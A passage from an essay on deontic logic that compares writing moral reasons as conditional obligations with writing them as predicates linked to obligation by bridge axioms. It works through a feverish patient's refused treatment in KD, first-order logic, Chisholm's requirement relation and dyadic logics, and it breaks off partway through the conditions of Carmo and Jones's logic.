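# Moral reasons as conditional norms or as predicates, and how each links reasons to obligations

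## Reasons, obligations and the logics that connect them

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. Moral philosophers often start instead from reasons, which are facts that count for or against doing something. What a person ought to do depends on what reasons there are, but the standard systems of deontic logic have a symbol for "it is obligatory that" and none for "is a reason for". Anyone who wants to turn a moral argument into a formal proof therefore has to decide how to represent reasons. One option is to write a reason as a conditional obligation, "if this fact holds, then that act is obligatory", and use the rules of the logic to derive obligations. The other is to treat "is a reason for" as an ordinary predicate, or represent the whole statement with a single unanalysed letter, and then add axioms that lead from reasons to obligations.

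Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) drew this contrast in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. They had language models translate short arguments, nearly half of them from ethics and bioethics, into four logics, and passed the translations to a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. One argument from their collection is short enough to follow through every encoding.

### The feverish patient

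A patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. A high fever has left the patient severely confused. Two moral principles bear on the case: one should respect other people's autonomy, and promoting other people's wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. Four letters abbreviate the sentences that matter:

- W: the treatment would save the patient's life
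- R: the patient refuses the treatment
- I: the patient is not competent
- T: the patient gets the treatment

Farjami and colleagues want to explain the verdict someone has reached, without arguing that it is morally correct.

A moral principle is general and mentions no particular patient. A reason is a particular fact that bears on a particular act. Given the principle about wellbeing, W is a reason to treat; given the principle about autonomy, R would normally be a reason not to. Each is a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts to some extent but other facts can still defeat it. (Older writing, following W. D. Ross, uses "prima facie" for much the same idea.) In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment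 outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell it; if neither reason defeats the other, one may tell it but need not. The all-things-considered obligation is what one ought to do once every reason has been taken into account. Deontic logicians use "ought" and "obligatory" interchangeably here. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, does the same but calls the habit somewhat unfortunate, since the everyday word for an obligation is "must".

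In *Reason Versus Ought*, Broome (2015) corrects Thomas Nagel's definition of a reason as a kind of predicate, on the grounds that predicates are features of language while reasons are features of the world. So when a logician "treats reasons as predicates", the predicate is the relational phrase "is a reason for", and the reason itself is still the fact that the patient refuses.

A reason can be defeated in more than one way. Suppose there is no fever and a competent adult refuses treatment. R then counts against treating, and W counts in favour. If R is stronger, one ought not to treat, although W is still a reason to treat. This is *outweighing*, in which a stronger reason defeats an opposing weaker one, but both keep their weight.

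When the fever is put back into the example, the fact I stops R from counting, without itself favouring treatment. If the treatment were useless, so that W was false, a delirious refusal would give nobody a reason to administer it. It would give such a reason if I favoured treatment. This kind of defeat is called *undercutting*. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, credit the distinction to the epistemologist John Pollock and illustrate it with testimony. Eric says that Tweety is a bird, which is a reason to believe it; then Rachael says that Eric is unreliable about birds. Her remark is no evidence that Tweety is something else, but it removes Eric's word from consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* has an example closer to the patient's case, in which coercion can prevent a promise from being a reason to do anything at all. Philosophers call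 such a fact a disabler. Promises and refusals both normally change what there is reason to do, but whether they do depends on the condition of the person who makes them.

A reason can also be weakened without being cancelled. Nair and Horty point out that if Rachael had said only that Eric's eyesight is poor, his word would still count, but for less. A mild fever might likewise weaken a refusal. The verdict about the patient therefore depends on the premise that the confusion is bad enough to cancel the refusal. A formalisation that had only weights would have to represent this cancellation as a weight of zero.

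### From principles to reasons, and from reasons to a verdict

The argument for treating the patient has two steps. The first derives reasons from principles and facts. One should respect autonomy and the patient refuses treatment, so the refusal is a reason not to treat. Similarly, the principle of wellbeing and the fact that treatment would save the patient's life give a reason to treat. The second step derives a verdict from these reasons. The refusal is set aside and the life-saving benefit remains, so one ought to treat.

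I can enter at either the first or the second step, and the sources differ about which. In Farjami and colleagues' account, both reasons exist before the undercut resolves the conflict between them, so I enters at the second step. On the disabler picture, R never becomes a reason, because a refusal made in delirium is not an exercise of autonomy and the principle does not apply to it, so I enters at the first step. Both placements give the same verdict, but they require different premises, so a formal proof has to choose one.

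Most of the philosophical argument concerns the second step. Nair and Horty ask how a reason can "generate the ought" and report two standard answers. Roderick Chisholm's is that a person ought to do something if and only if there is an undefeated reason to do it. The more general answer, from Kurt Baier, Gilbert Harman and Mark Schroeder among others, is that a person ought to do something if and only if the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against. On both answers, the feverish patient ought to be treated, since W is unopposed.

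Neither answer is trivial. Some philosophers hold that "ought" means "has most reason to", which would make the second step a matter of definition. Broome objects that the ordinary concepts are related by explanation. On his view, the balance of reasons can *make it the case* that one ought to act, and what explains a fact is different from that fact. Others doubt that what one ought to do is always what one has most reason to do, because it often seems permissible to do less than the best. Anyone who writes a rule for deriving obligations from reasons takes a side in this dispute, whether the rule is an added axiom or part of the logic.

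Broome also warns that not every fact that helps explain an obligation is a reason, which bears on I. The fact that $2,000 is less than $2,500 may help explain why Caroline is in debt and so ought to visit her bank, but it is hardly a reason to visit the bank. Similarly, the patient's incompetence helps explain why one ought to treat, but it would be a mistake to present it in a proof as a reason to treat.

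### The logic needed

First-order logic builds sentences from *terms*, which name things, and *predicates*, which express a property of those things or a relation between them. If w names the fact that the treatment would save the patient's life, and t names the act of treating, then Reason(w, t) means that the fact is a reason for the act. The lower-case w and t are names, whereas W and T are whole sentences, which can be true or false. General statements use *quantifiers*, where ∀x means "every x is such that" and ∃x means "some x is such that".

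A coarser option is the *propositional constant*, a single letter that stands for a whole sentence. W, R, I and T are propositional constants, and so is Q if it abbreviates "the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat". A human reader knows that Q is related to W and T, but nothing in the logic connects them, so it would treat Q the same way if Q stood for "it is raining".

A model is any assignment of truth and falsity that respects the meanings of the logical symbols. Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are true. A single *countermodel*, a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, refutes a claim of entailment.

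The logic KD, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents under the name "standard deontic logic", adds to propositional logic one operator O, "it is obligatory that". Its models contain possible worlds, and from the standpoint of each world some worlds count as acceptable. The truth condition is this:

Oφ is true at a world i if and only if φ is true at every world that is acceptable from i.

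The world i need not be acceptable from its own standpoint, so OT can be true while T is false; people do violate obligations. Permission is the absence of an obligation to the contrary: Pφ abbreviates ¬O¬φ, where ¬ means "not". KD then has one further requirement, called seriality, that from every world at least one world is acceptable. This secures axiom D:

Oφ → Pφ

Seriality ensures that Oφ implies Pφ. Suppose Oφ is true at i. By seriality, there is a world j acceptable from i, and φ is true at j. So ¬φ is not true at every acceptable world, which means that O¬φ is false and Pφ is true.

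D rules out OT and O¬T together. Anyone writing reasons with O alone therefore cannot record W's support for T as OT and R's support for ¬T as O¬T and then ask which prevails, because the premises are already inconsistent. One response to moral conflict is therefore to insist that KD is a logic of all-things-considered obligations only. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and your child is choking, KD can express that you ought to rush to the hospital, but not that the promise still counted for something.

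The same truth condition shows why a constant is a weak way to write a reason, because W and Q together do not entail OT. A model with two worlds shows this. W and Q are true at the first world, and T is false at the second. The second world is the only one acceptable from the first, and it is also acceptable from itself, so seriality holds. OT is therefore false at the first world, although both premises are true there. In other words, KD allows the patient to go untreated in the only acceptable course of events, even though the benefit "is a reason" to treat. Deriving OT requires another premise, such as Q → OT. An axiom that leads in this way from statements about reasons to statements about obligations is a *bridge axiom*.

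*Dyadic* deontic logics have a two-place operator, O(A/F), read as "if F, then A is obligatory". For example, O(T/W) could be read as "if the treatment would save the patient's life, then giving it is obligatory". Since Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963, deontic logicians have agreed almost without exception that no combination of the one-place O with the ordinary "if … then", such as W → OT, captures conditional obligations. Dyadic systems give O(A/F) its own truth condition, usually by ranking worlds from better to worse.

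A logic is *monotonic* when adding premises never removes a conclusion. First-order logic and KD are monotonic, as is any logic that defines entailment as above, because a further premise can only shrink the set of models that make all the premises true, and a conclusion that held in all the old models holds in all that remain. Moral reasoning often seems not to be monotonic. We may conclude that we ought not to treat the patient when we learn that the patient refuses, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn of the delirium. In a monotonic logic, premises that yield O¬T from R still yield it after we add I. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses a related observation, that a new norm can override or invalidate earlier ones, to motivate a non-monotonic logic. Those who keep a monotonic logic have to anticipate the exception and build it into the premises.

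### Inside the logic or outside it

If you are obliged to submit an assignment, you are permitted to submit it. Farjami and colleagues use this inference to introduce a pair of terms that appears to be their own. In KD the inference is *logic-internal*: it is an instance of axiom D and is available whatever the subject matter. In first-order logic it is *logic-external*. There "Obligatory" and "Permitted" are two predicates with no more connection between them than "red" and "square", and a countermodel needs only one object, the act of submitting, to which the first predicate applies and the second does not. To exclude that model one has to add

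∀x (Obligatory(x) → Permitted(x))

as an axiom about obligations, alongside whatever axioms one has about assignments.

The boundary depends partly on which logic one starts from. The prover in the 2026 experiments works in higher-order logic, which, unlike first-order logic, can quantify over properties, and the file that defines KD there postulates seriality as an axiom. Viewed from higher-order logic, D therefore also rests on an added axiom. D is internal to KD in the sense that it holds for every sentence one can put after O and is already in place when someone formalises the patient's case.

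Whether a logic *should* have principles about obligation built in is an older dispute. Nair describes a neutrality thesis, on which logic must not decide between competing ethical theories. KD has as a theorem that if doing both a and b is obligatory, then doing a is obligatory. Some serious ethical theories are incompatible with this theorem, and a defender of neutrality would disqualify it for that reason even if those theories are false. Anyone who thinks that a person who has made two incompatible promises has two incompatible obligations can make the same complaint about axiom D. Nair rejects neutrality and holds that deontic logic and ethics answer to the same body of evidence, with neither having priority. That seems the more workable view for judging encodings. On either view, a link is still controversial when it is internal to the logic, but a reader of the proof is less likely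 to notice the controversy there than in the list of premises.

The assignment example concerns how a logic expresses *obligation*. How it expresses the *reason* is a separate matter, but the two are easy to confuse because Farjami and colleagues use the terms "internal" and "external" for both. In their comparison, first-order logic is external in both respects, with "is a reason for" as one more predicate. The dyadic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones is internal in both, at least in the example of the feverish patient, where both reasons are translated as conditional norms.

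KD is internal about obligation but external about reasons. Its obligation operator expresses both the verdict, OT, and the command to respect autonomy, and D governs both. But the statement that a fact is a reason for an act was written in KD as a propositional constant, like Q above, and nothing in KD allows OT to be derived from Q. KD had the highest success rate of the four logics over the whole collection, yet it produced no valid proof for the feverish patient. Its overall score may be evidence for building obligation into the logic, but it is not evidence for writing reasons as conditional obligations, because this patient's reasons were not written that way in KD.

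## Reasons as predicates or constants, and the axioms that link them to obligations

A prover can infer almost nothing from a propositional constant. Let Q stand for "the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat". Even if W and Q are true at every possible world, OT can be false. It is false in a model with a single world, acceptable from its own standpoint, where W and Q are true and T is false.

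This result holds beyond the medical example and does not depend on KD. Suppose some premises that do not contain Q fail to entail a conclusion that does not contain Q. Then some countermodel makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If we make Q true at every world of that countermodel, the premises and conclusion keep their truth values because they do not contain Q, so the countermodel still works. Adding Q to the premises therefore never yields a new conclusion that does not contain Q. The same argument works for ¬Q, so denying that the benefit is a reason has no effect on what one ought to do. Q is also independent of W, the fact that is supposed to be the reason, since Q can be true in a model where W is false and the treatment would save nobody.

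If a constant Q represents a reason, only a further premise containing Q can connect it to anything else. After the first KD proof for the feverish patient failed, the language model in Farjami and colleagues' experiment generated a sentence meaning roughly that if the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and something undercuts the reason not to treat, then one ought to treat. This can be written (B ∧ U) → OT, where B and U stand for the two conditions. But B and U are new constants, and nothing entails them without further premises about them. The sentence also applies to only one patient, so a case about a blood transfusion would need new constants and a new premise.

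### Names for facts and actions

A predicate allows a single axiom to cover every reason. But predicates attach to names, so we must first treat facts and actions as objects, which logicians call *reification*. Let r name the refusal and i the patient's incompetence, alongside w for the life-saving benefit and t for the act of treating.

A name can't be true or false, so we also need a predicate Obtains, where Obtains(w) means that the treatment would save the patient's life. A proof that uses both the name w and the sentence W must include the premise Obtains(w) ↔ W.

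There are several ways to form the names. Montague (1978), in *Toward a Theory of Moral Reasoning*, puts quoted sentences in the argument places. *Representing Knowledge about Norms* names properties instead, and writes Holds(P, X, t) for "P is true of X at state t". This allows quantification over properties within first-order logic and makes moral necessity a predicate instead of a modal operator.

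The first-order translations in Farjami and colleagues' experiment use events. Donald Davidson proposed that verbs of action have a hidden place for an event, and in the "neo-Davidsonian" version of his idea each participant in the event gets a predicate of its own. "The patient refuses the treatment" becomes

∃e (Refusing(e) ∧ Agent(e, p) ∧ Theme(e, d))

where p is the patient and d is the treatment. The event e is already an object, so once we call it r we can say that r is a reason.

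This suits the refusal, which took place, but not the benefit. W means that the treatment *would* save the patient's life, whereas a formula beginning ∃e (Saving(e) ∧ …) means that a saving takes place, which is false if nobody treats the patient. The act raises the same difficulty, because we must be able to say that someone ought to treat the patient even if nobody ever does. So t has to name a kind of act and w a state of affairs, and the event formulas supply neither without extra work.

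A formalization must also settle how to represent reasons *against* an act. Montague defines a feature's counting against an act as its counting in favour of refraining from that act, which presupposes that refraining can be named. *A Framework for Deontic Reasoning in Predicate Logic (1998)* defends a predicate of obligation that applies to action names, arguing that we ordinarily speak of duties to perform actions, whereas operators attach to sentences about states of affairs. It considers several ways of negating an action and rejects them all, since failing to perform an action is not itself an action. It therefore gives prohibition its own undefined predicate. The same difficulty with negating actions is a reason to use a separate predicate ReasonAgainst(f, a) rather than Reason(f, not-a).

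Reification also hides the logical relations between actions. If the law gives drivers a reason to drive slower than fifty miles per hour, to use Nair's example from *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s*, it seems they also have a reason to drive slower than one hundred. With an operator that attaches to sentences, the parallel inference for obligations follows once we add that anything slower than fifty is slower than one hundred. Names of actions have no such logical connection, so we would have to add a predicate for one act's involving another, the facts about which acts involve which, and the principle that a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever that involves, which Nair calls Single Reason Closure. Nair accepts this principle but acknowledges that some readers will find it implausible.

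### Building the bridge

The patient's case starts from the premises Obtains(w) and Reason(w, t), and the goal is Ought(t), where Ought is a predicate of acts. As with Q, the premises do not entail the goal. The simplest bridge axiom makes every reason that obtains yield an obligation:

∀f ∀a (Obtains(f) ∧ Reason(f, a) → Ought(a))

Substituting w for f and t for a gives Ought(t) in one step. But the axiom also gives Ought(t) when the patient is competent, and it makes telling every funny joke obligatory. If reasons against an act forbid it just as automatically, a competent refusal leads to a contradiction. Montague similarly objects to reading "It is wrong to hurt people" as "if an act hurts someone, it is wrong", because he thinks this reading leads to a rigid and legalistic picture of moral reasoning.

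An obvious repair is to let a reason yield an obligation only if nothing opposes it:

∀f ∀a (Obtains(f) ∧ Reason(f, a) ∧ ¬∃g (Obtains(g) ∧ ReasonAgainst(g, a)) → Ought(a))

To use this no-opposition axiom we have to deal with the refusal. Suppose that incompetence prevents the refusal from being a reason at all:

Obtains(i) → ¬ReasonAgainst(r, t)

Together with Obtains(i), this gives ¬ReasonAgainst(r, t). Ought(t) does not yet follow, because the axiom requires that *no* fact count against treating, and so far we have excluded only r. In some models of these premises, another object that the premises don't mention obtains and is a reason against t. Ought(t) can be false in those models, but the premises entail it only if it is true in all their models.

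The missing premise is that there are no other opposing reasons:

∀g (Obtains(g) ∧ ReasonAgainst(g, t) → g = r)

We can call this the completeness premise, and it lets us finish the proof. If some g obtained and were a reason against treating, then by completeness g would be the refusal, so the refusal would be a reason against treating. That contradicts what we derived from the patient's incompetence. Hence there is no such g, and the axiom gives Ought(t).

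Now suppose the doctor discovers that the treatment will permanently blind the patient. We call this fact b and add Obtains(b) and ReasonAgainst(b, t). The completeness premise implies that b = r, so the refusal is a reason against treating after all, and the premises contradict each other. First-order logic is monotonic, so the old proof of Ought(t) remains valid. Every other conclusion also follows from the contradictory premises, including that one ought not to treat. A consistency check, like the one Farjami and colleagues run on each translation, could detect the contradiction, but someone would still have to identify the completeness premise as the one to give up and replace it with one that lists the blindness.

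This is a strange way for a moral argument to change, because the doctor has learned something new about the treatment but has to drop a premise about every fact in the world. People make such claims tacitly all the time and drop them without noticing, but in a monotonic logic they have to appear as premises. *Representing Knowledge about Norms* avoids this for rules with exceptions by giving up classical inference and writing the rules as defaults, which apply unless something blocks them.

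The no-opposition axiom has another defect. Suppose the treatment involves an injection, and the sting of the needle, n, is a very slight reason against it. The axiom then no longer applies, and we cannot derive an obligation to save the patient's life, because saving it would hurt a little. To fix this we need a comparison between reasons:

∀f ∀a (Obtains(f) ∧ Reason(f, a) ∧ ∀g (Obtains(g) ∧ ReasonAgainst(g, a) → Outweighs(f, g)) → Ought(a))

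A reason that obtains yields an obligation if it outweighs every opposing reason that obtains. If we add the premise Outweighs(w, n) and include n in the completeness premise's list, Ought(t) follows again.

This outweighing axiom lets us weaken the completeness premise. We no longer have to list the opposing reasons, only to assert that w outweighs any there may be apart from the refusal. That would still hold if we discovered a second needle, and it would hold if we discovered the blindness too, provided that saving a life outweighs losing one's sight. But the premise is still a claim about facts nobody has looked at yet, and it is now very close to the condition the axiom was supposed to test, so a sceptic about the verdict would reject it first.

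All three axioms are one-way conditionals, so they can establish obligations but not rule them out. If the patient is competent and w does not outweigh the refusal, the outweighing axiom does not apply, and Ought(t) is true in some models and false in others. Deriving ¬Ought(t) requires the converse, that one ought to do something *only if* a sufficiently strong reason supports it. Nair reports that almost everyone who explains oughts by reasons accepts at least that whenever one ought to do something, there is a reason to do it.

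In an example from Nair and Horty, I have promised to lend a friend $5 and to give $5 to charity. I have $15, and a film costs $7, so I ought not to see the film. If every ought requires a reason, there must be a reason for me not to see it, although neither promise had anything to do with films. A proof would have to derive this reason from the promises and the arithmetic, using axioms about how reasons generate other reasons. Nair's solution distinguishes derivative from non-derivative reasons and gives up the stronger claim that every ought is explained partly by a reason for that very act.

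### Chisholm's relation of requirement

Roderick Chisholm developed a more systematic bridge in "The Ethics of Requirement" (1964), and returned to it ten years later in "Practical Reason and the Logic of Requirement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* sets out the earlier version. Chisholm takes one relation as primitive: pRq, "p would require q". My promising to meet you for lunch would require my meeting you. If I do promise, an actual requirement comes into being, which amounts to a prima facie obligation. Then I come across an injured stranger whom only I am qualified to help. The promise together with the stranger's injuries does not require lunch, so the injuries *override* the requirement. What one ought to do, all things considered, is what some non-overridden requirement demands:

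q is obligatory =df ∃p (pRq ∧ p occurs ∧ ¬∃s (s occurs ∧ ¬((p ∧ s)Rq)))

In words, something that occurs requires q, and nothing else that occurs would stop it from requiring q if the two were combined. The definition depends on R differing from "if … then" in first-order logic, in that p can require q even when p and s together do not.

Chisholm hoped to define all the central concepts of ethics from requirement, so he did not invent this link just to rescue a particular proof. Permission and prohibition follow from obligation in the usual way. The definition mentions neither weights nor reasons against. An overrider can be a weightier demand, such as the need to help the injured stranger, or a disabler, such as the promise having been extracted at gunpoint. Treating both alike keeps the definition simple but loses the difference between outweighing and undercutting.

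In the case of the feverish patient, suppose that the life-saving benefit requires treatment, wRt. If a refusal is enough to override this, then (w ∧ r)Rt is false. Adding the fever does not make it true, because R relates the benefit and the refusal themselves, and the fever changes neither. So w alone cannot make treatment obligatory, even though the refusal was delirious. The definition can still make treatment obligatory through a larger state of affairs, w ∧ r ∧ i, if that requires treatment and nothing overrides it. But then the patient's incompetence, i, is part of what requires treatment, when its role was only to cancel the refusal. The alternative is to say that a refusal alone never overrides the benefit, and that only a refusal combined with competence does. Then w can make treatment obligatory on its own, but the exception about competence has to be built into the account of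 what refusals do.

Chisholm's definition also needs a completeness premise, and a more demanding one than the outweighing axiom, which required checking only the reasons against treating. To prove that treatment is obligatory because of w, one has to show that w and s together require treatment for *every* s that occurs. This includes seemingly irrelevant facts such as rain, because the logic does not guarantee that (w ∧ rain)Rt follows from wRt. In practice one would add a single premise that nothing overrides w, and delete it when something does.

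According to the encyclopedia entry, Chisholm held that prima facie obligations can conflict but all-things-considered obligations cannot. The definition alone does not rule out conflicts between all-things-considered obligations. Suppose p makes q obligatory and p′ makes ¬q obligatory. Since neither overrides the other, p and p′ together require both q and ¬q. This is a contradiction only if we add the axiom that nothing can require both an outcome and its negation. The axiom is plausible, but someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas would reject it.

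Montague's theory is also a principled bridge, but its primitive is "positive relevance", a relation between a feature such as being an instance of promise-keeping and a moral predicate such as "obligatory". Statements of positive relevance are substantive moral principles, and Montague uses them to define when one sentence is a reason for *believing* another. For example, the claims that promise-keeping is positively relevant to obligation and that this act keeps a promise are together a reason for believing that the act is obligatory, but they do not entail it. When features pull in opposite directions, the definition gives no general answer until one adds a comparison of consequences. If performing the act has better consequences than refraining, this comparison and the claims about the conflicting features together are a reason for believing that the act is obligatory. Montague thinks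 many moral philosophers would resolve conflicts this way. But if a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, this approach would support treatment whenever survival counts as the better consequence, which defenders of autonomy deny.

Farjami and colleagues complain that representing reasons as predicates or constants leads to "fragile, ad hoc refinements". Definitions like Chisholm's do not seem to me ad hoc. They are general, they come before any particular case, and they can be criticized as theories of obligation, none of which is true of (B ∧ U) → OT. They are still external to the logic, but so is any substantive theory of what reasons do, so this is a poor ground for calling them ad hoc. The charge of fragility is harder to answer, because the general definition does not settle which requirements hold in a particular case or whether anything overrides them. The premises about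 those matters remain specific to the case.

The experiment is weak evidence against treating reasons as predicates. In first-order logic, the language model had to write its own explanatory sentences linking reasons to obligation, while the KD file supplied the logic of obligation from the start. A fair comparison would give the prover a general bridge axiom for Reason(f, a) in advance, so that the language model would only have to supply the facts.

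### What the predicate can express

With constants, "there is some reason to treat" needs a separate letter that has no connection to Q. The predicate lets us write it as ∃f (Obtains(f) ∧ Reason(f, t)), which follows from the premises about the benefit. We can also write a moral principle such as "a refusal of a treatment is a reason against giving it" as a single axiom about all refusals and all treatments. This axiom covers the blood transfusion as well as the fever, but it must include an exception for incompetence.

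The predicate can also describe a reason that exists but is outweighed. In the needle case, Obtains(n), ReasonAgainst(n, t), Outweighs(w, n) and Ought(t) are all true without paradox. The sting remains recorded as a reason against the treatment, which is useful if there is a painless alternative to consider later.

Because reasons are now objects, we can write general axioms about their relative strength. Nair and Horty give several sources for such rankings. A colonel's orders override a major's, national laws typically override state laws, and a meteorologist's forecast deserves more trust than a passer-by's. We can write each of these as a first-order axiom with Outweighs in its conclusion. We can also argue about the ranking inside the logic, by deriving from further premises that one reason outweighs another. Reason-Based Logic, a formalism from the study of legal reasoning, takes the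 idea that we can reason about reasons much further.

Nair and Horty find it natural to assume that no reason outweighs itself, and that if one reason outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, the first outweighs the third. They doubt that one of any two reasons must be stronger. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting with the Free French and staying with his mother, faced reasons that may not be comparable. Someone who has promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening faces reasons of equal strength. The outweighing axiom does not settle either case, which seems right.

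The outweighing axiom gives the wrong result when reasons add up. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, Max is invited to an inconvenient wedding. The inconvenience outweighs the pleasure of seeing his aunt Olive and the pleasure of seeing his aunt Petunia, taken separately, but not the pleasure of seeing both. Because the axiom compares reasons one at a time, it implies that Max ought to stay at home. The common view that the reasons in favour must *together* outweigh the reasons against avoids this result, but it needs a way to combine reasons.

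We can introduce the presence of both aunts as an additional object and declare that it outweighs the inconvenience. It then follows that Max ought to go to the wedding, but the strength of the combined reason is a separate premise, with no stated connection to the strength of its parts. Nair and Horty know of no successful general account of that connection, and simple addition fails. For example, two symptoms may suggest different diseases that are both treated with the same drug, so that each symptom is a reason to give it. If the two symptoms together indicate a third disease, for which the drug is unsuitable, a bridge axiom that summed their weights would wrongly make the case for the drug strongest when both symptoms are present.

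## Reasons as conditional obligations, and how an obligation is detached

We needed bridge axioms because the formulas for reasons did not mention obligation. We can instead write the role of the life-saving benefit as "if the treatment would save the patient's life, the patient ought to get it". Obligation is then already part of the formula, and the remaining task is to get it out. Logicians call the step from this conditional and the fact W to "the patient ought to get the treatment" *factual detachment*. Whether the step is valid depends on how we write the conditional, for which there are three candidates:

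- W → OT
- O(W → T)
- O(T/W)

### Two translations with the one-place operator

W → OT allows detachment, since W → OT and W give OT by modus ponens, but it is true too easily. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that an ordinary "if … then" is true whenever its antecedent is false. If the treatment would do nothing for this patient, W → OT is true, but so is W → O¬T, which would make saving a life a reason to withhold treatment. Denying the norm is also a problem. Someone who thinks that saving a life does not always make treatment obligatory would write ¬(W → OT), which entails W, so a general doubt about ethics would commit them to a medical claim about the patient.

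In O(W → T), the operator applies to the whole conditional, so the fact W no longer lets us detach OT. Suppose W is true and T is false at one world, and the only world acceptable from it is one where both are false. W → T is true at the acceptable world, so O(W → T) is true at the first world, as is W, but OT is false there. W → T can be satisfied either by treating the patient or by the patient's not needing treatment, and the acceptable world satisfies it in the second way.

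O(W → T) does allow *deontic detachment*, the step from O(W → T) and OW to OT. But OW means that it ought to be the case that the treatment would save the patient's life. This would be true only if the patient were in mortal danger, and nobody thinks that patients ought to be in mortal danger. O(W → T) is also equivalent to O(¬T → ¬W), so a reason to treat would strangely imply that it ought to be the case that, if the patient goes untreated, the treatment would not have saved them.

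Chisholm's 1963 puzzle shows that mixing the two translations does not help. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. If G means that Jones goes and M means that he tells them, the set can be written as OG, O(G → M), ¬G → O¬M and ¬G. Deontic detachment gives OM and factual detachment gives O¬M, but axiom D rules out having both. If we rewrite the second sentence as G → OM, it follows from ¬G. If we rewrite the third as O(¬G → ¬M), it follows from OG. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes how, in many logics with a one-place operator, such sets become inconsistent or lose some other plausible property, such as the independence of their members.

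### The best worlds in which the treatment would save a life

KD sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 to rank them instead, and Lennart Åqvist developed the idea into a family of modal logics. The weakest of these, system E, is the logic DDLE in Farjami and colleagues' experiment. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, define its models by a set of worlds and a relation ≻, where x ≻ y means that x is better than y. The relation can be any relation at all, and need not even be transitive. The best A-worlds are the A-worlds to which no A-world is better:

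best(A) = {x : A is true at x, and there is no y ≻ x at which A is true}

O(B/A) is true if and only if B is true at every world in best(A).

Four worlds are enough for the patient.

| World | W: would the treatment save the patient's life? | T: does the patient get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no |

Suppose each world in the table is better than all those below it. It is best not to need the treatment and not to get it, and worst to need it and not get it. The best W-world is world 3, where T is true, so O(T/W) is true.

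An unconditional obligation OT is short for O(T/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it is true only if T is true at the best of all the worlds. That is world 1, where T is false, so OT is false even though O(T/W) is true and W is true at worlds 3 and 4. Factual detachment therefore fails in DDLE. The model also makes O¬T true, including at world 4, where the patient is dying without the treatment. This makes sense if O describes how things would ideally be, since ideally nobody would need the treatment, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do for a patient who does.

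O(T/W) avoids the trivial truth of W → OT. At world 1, where W is false, O(T/W) is still true and O(¬T/W) is still false, because we check the best W-worlds wherever we evaluate the formula. Both formulas are trivially true, however, when best(W) is empty, which happens if W is true at no world or if for every W-world there is a better W-world. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use a related truth condition that makes both formulas false when W is impossible.

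DDLE also rejects *strengthening of the antecedent*, the step from O(T/W) to O(T/W ∧ R). If the patient consents in all the best W-worlds, we can't use those worlds to work out what to do when the patient refuses. Ciabattoni and colleagues regard the failure of this principle and of factual detachment as the main formal feature we should expect of norms that allow exceptions. Someone who wants to write a reason as O(T/W) can welcome the failure of strengthening, because new facts can change what ought to be done. But without factual detachment, the obligation O(T) doesn't follow from the reason even when W is true.

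Deontic detachment, by contrast, is valid in DDLE. Suppose OA and O(B/A) are true, and let x be any of the best worlds, meaning that no world is better than x. Since OA is true, A is true at x. No A-world is better than x, so x is one of the best A-worlds. Since O(B/A) is true, B is also true at x. This holds for all the best worlds, so OB is true. Chisholm's puzzle stays consistent, because we can derive that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming but not that he ought not to. Deontic detachment does not help with the patient case, since we would again need OW.

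Prakken and Sergot identify a valid replacement for factual detachment. It uses □W, which means that W is settled, or true at every world under consideration. □W and O(T/W) together imply OT, because if every world is a W-world, the best worlds and the best W-worlds are the same. If we delete worlds 1 and 2 from the table, world 3 becomes the best world and OT becomes true.

In a theorem prover, whether an obligation detaches can depend on whether the user enters the patient's condition as a fact about one world or about all of them. The Isabelle files for KD and for Carmo and Jones's logic define brackets that mean "true at every world", and the prompt that Farjami and colleagues used for KD lists this notation. Entering W inside these brackets asserts that W is settled. O(T/W) then yields OT even in DDLE, and O(W → T) yields OT in KD. Asserting W at every world makes proofs easier, but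 it removes from the model every world in which the treatment is useless.

### What is fixed and what is still open

In Carmo and Jones's logic, what is settled can differ from world to world. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, translated this logic into higher-order logic, proved that a formula is valid exactly when its translation is, and implemented the translation in Isabelle/HOL. Farjami and colleagues refer to this version for DDL_CJ.

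In this logic, each world s has two sets of alternatives. The set av(s) contains the "actual versions" of s, which we can think of as the ways things can still go, given what is already fixed. The set pv(s) contains the "potential versions" of s, which include all the actual versions as well as those that were once open but no longer are. □ₐA means that A is true throughout av(s), so A is actually fixed. ◇ₐA means that A is true somewhere in av(s), so A is actually possible. □ₚ and ◇ₚ are defined in the same way for pv(s).

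A function called ob, rather than a ranking of worlds, determines what is obligatory. It takes a context, which is a set X of worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory there. A proposition is also a set of worlds, and ‖T‖ is the set of worlds where T is true. The function must satisfy five conditions, which Carmo and Jones number 5(a) to 5(e). In the Isabelle version, they are as follows.

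- **5(a)** ∅ ∉ ob(X). Nothing impossible is obligatory.
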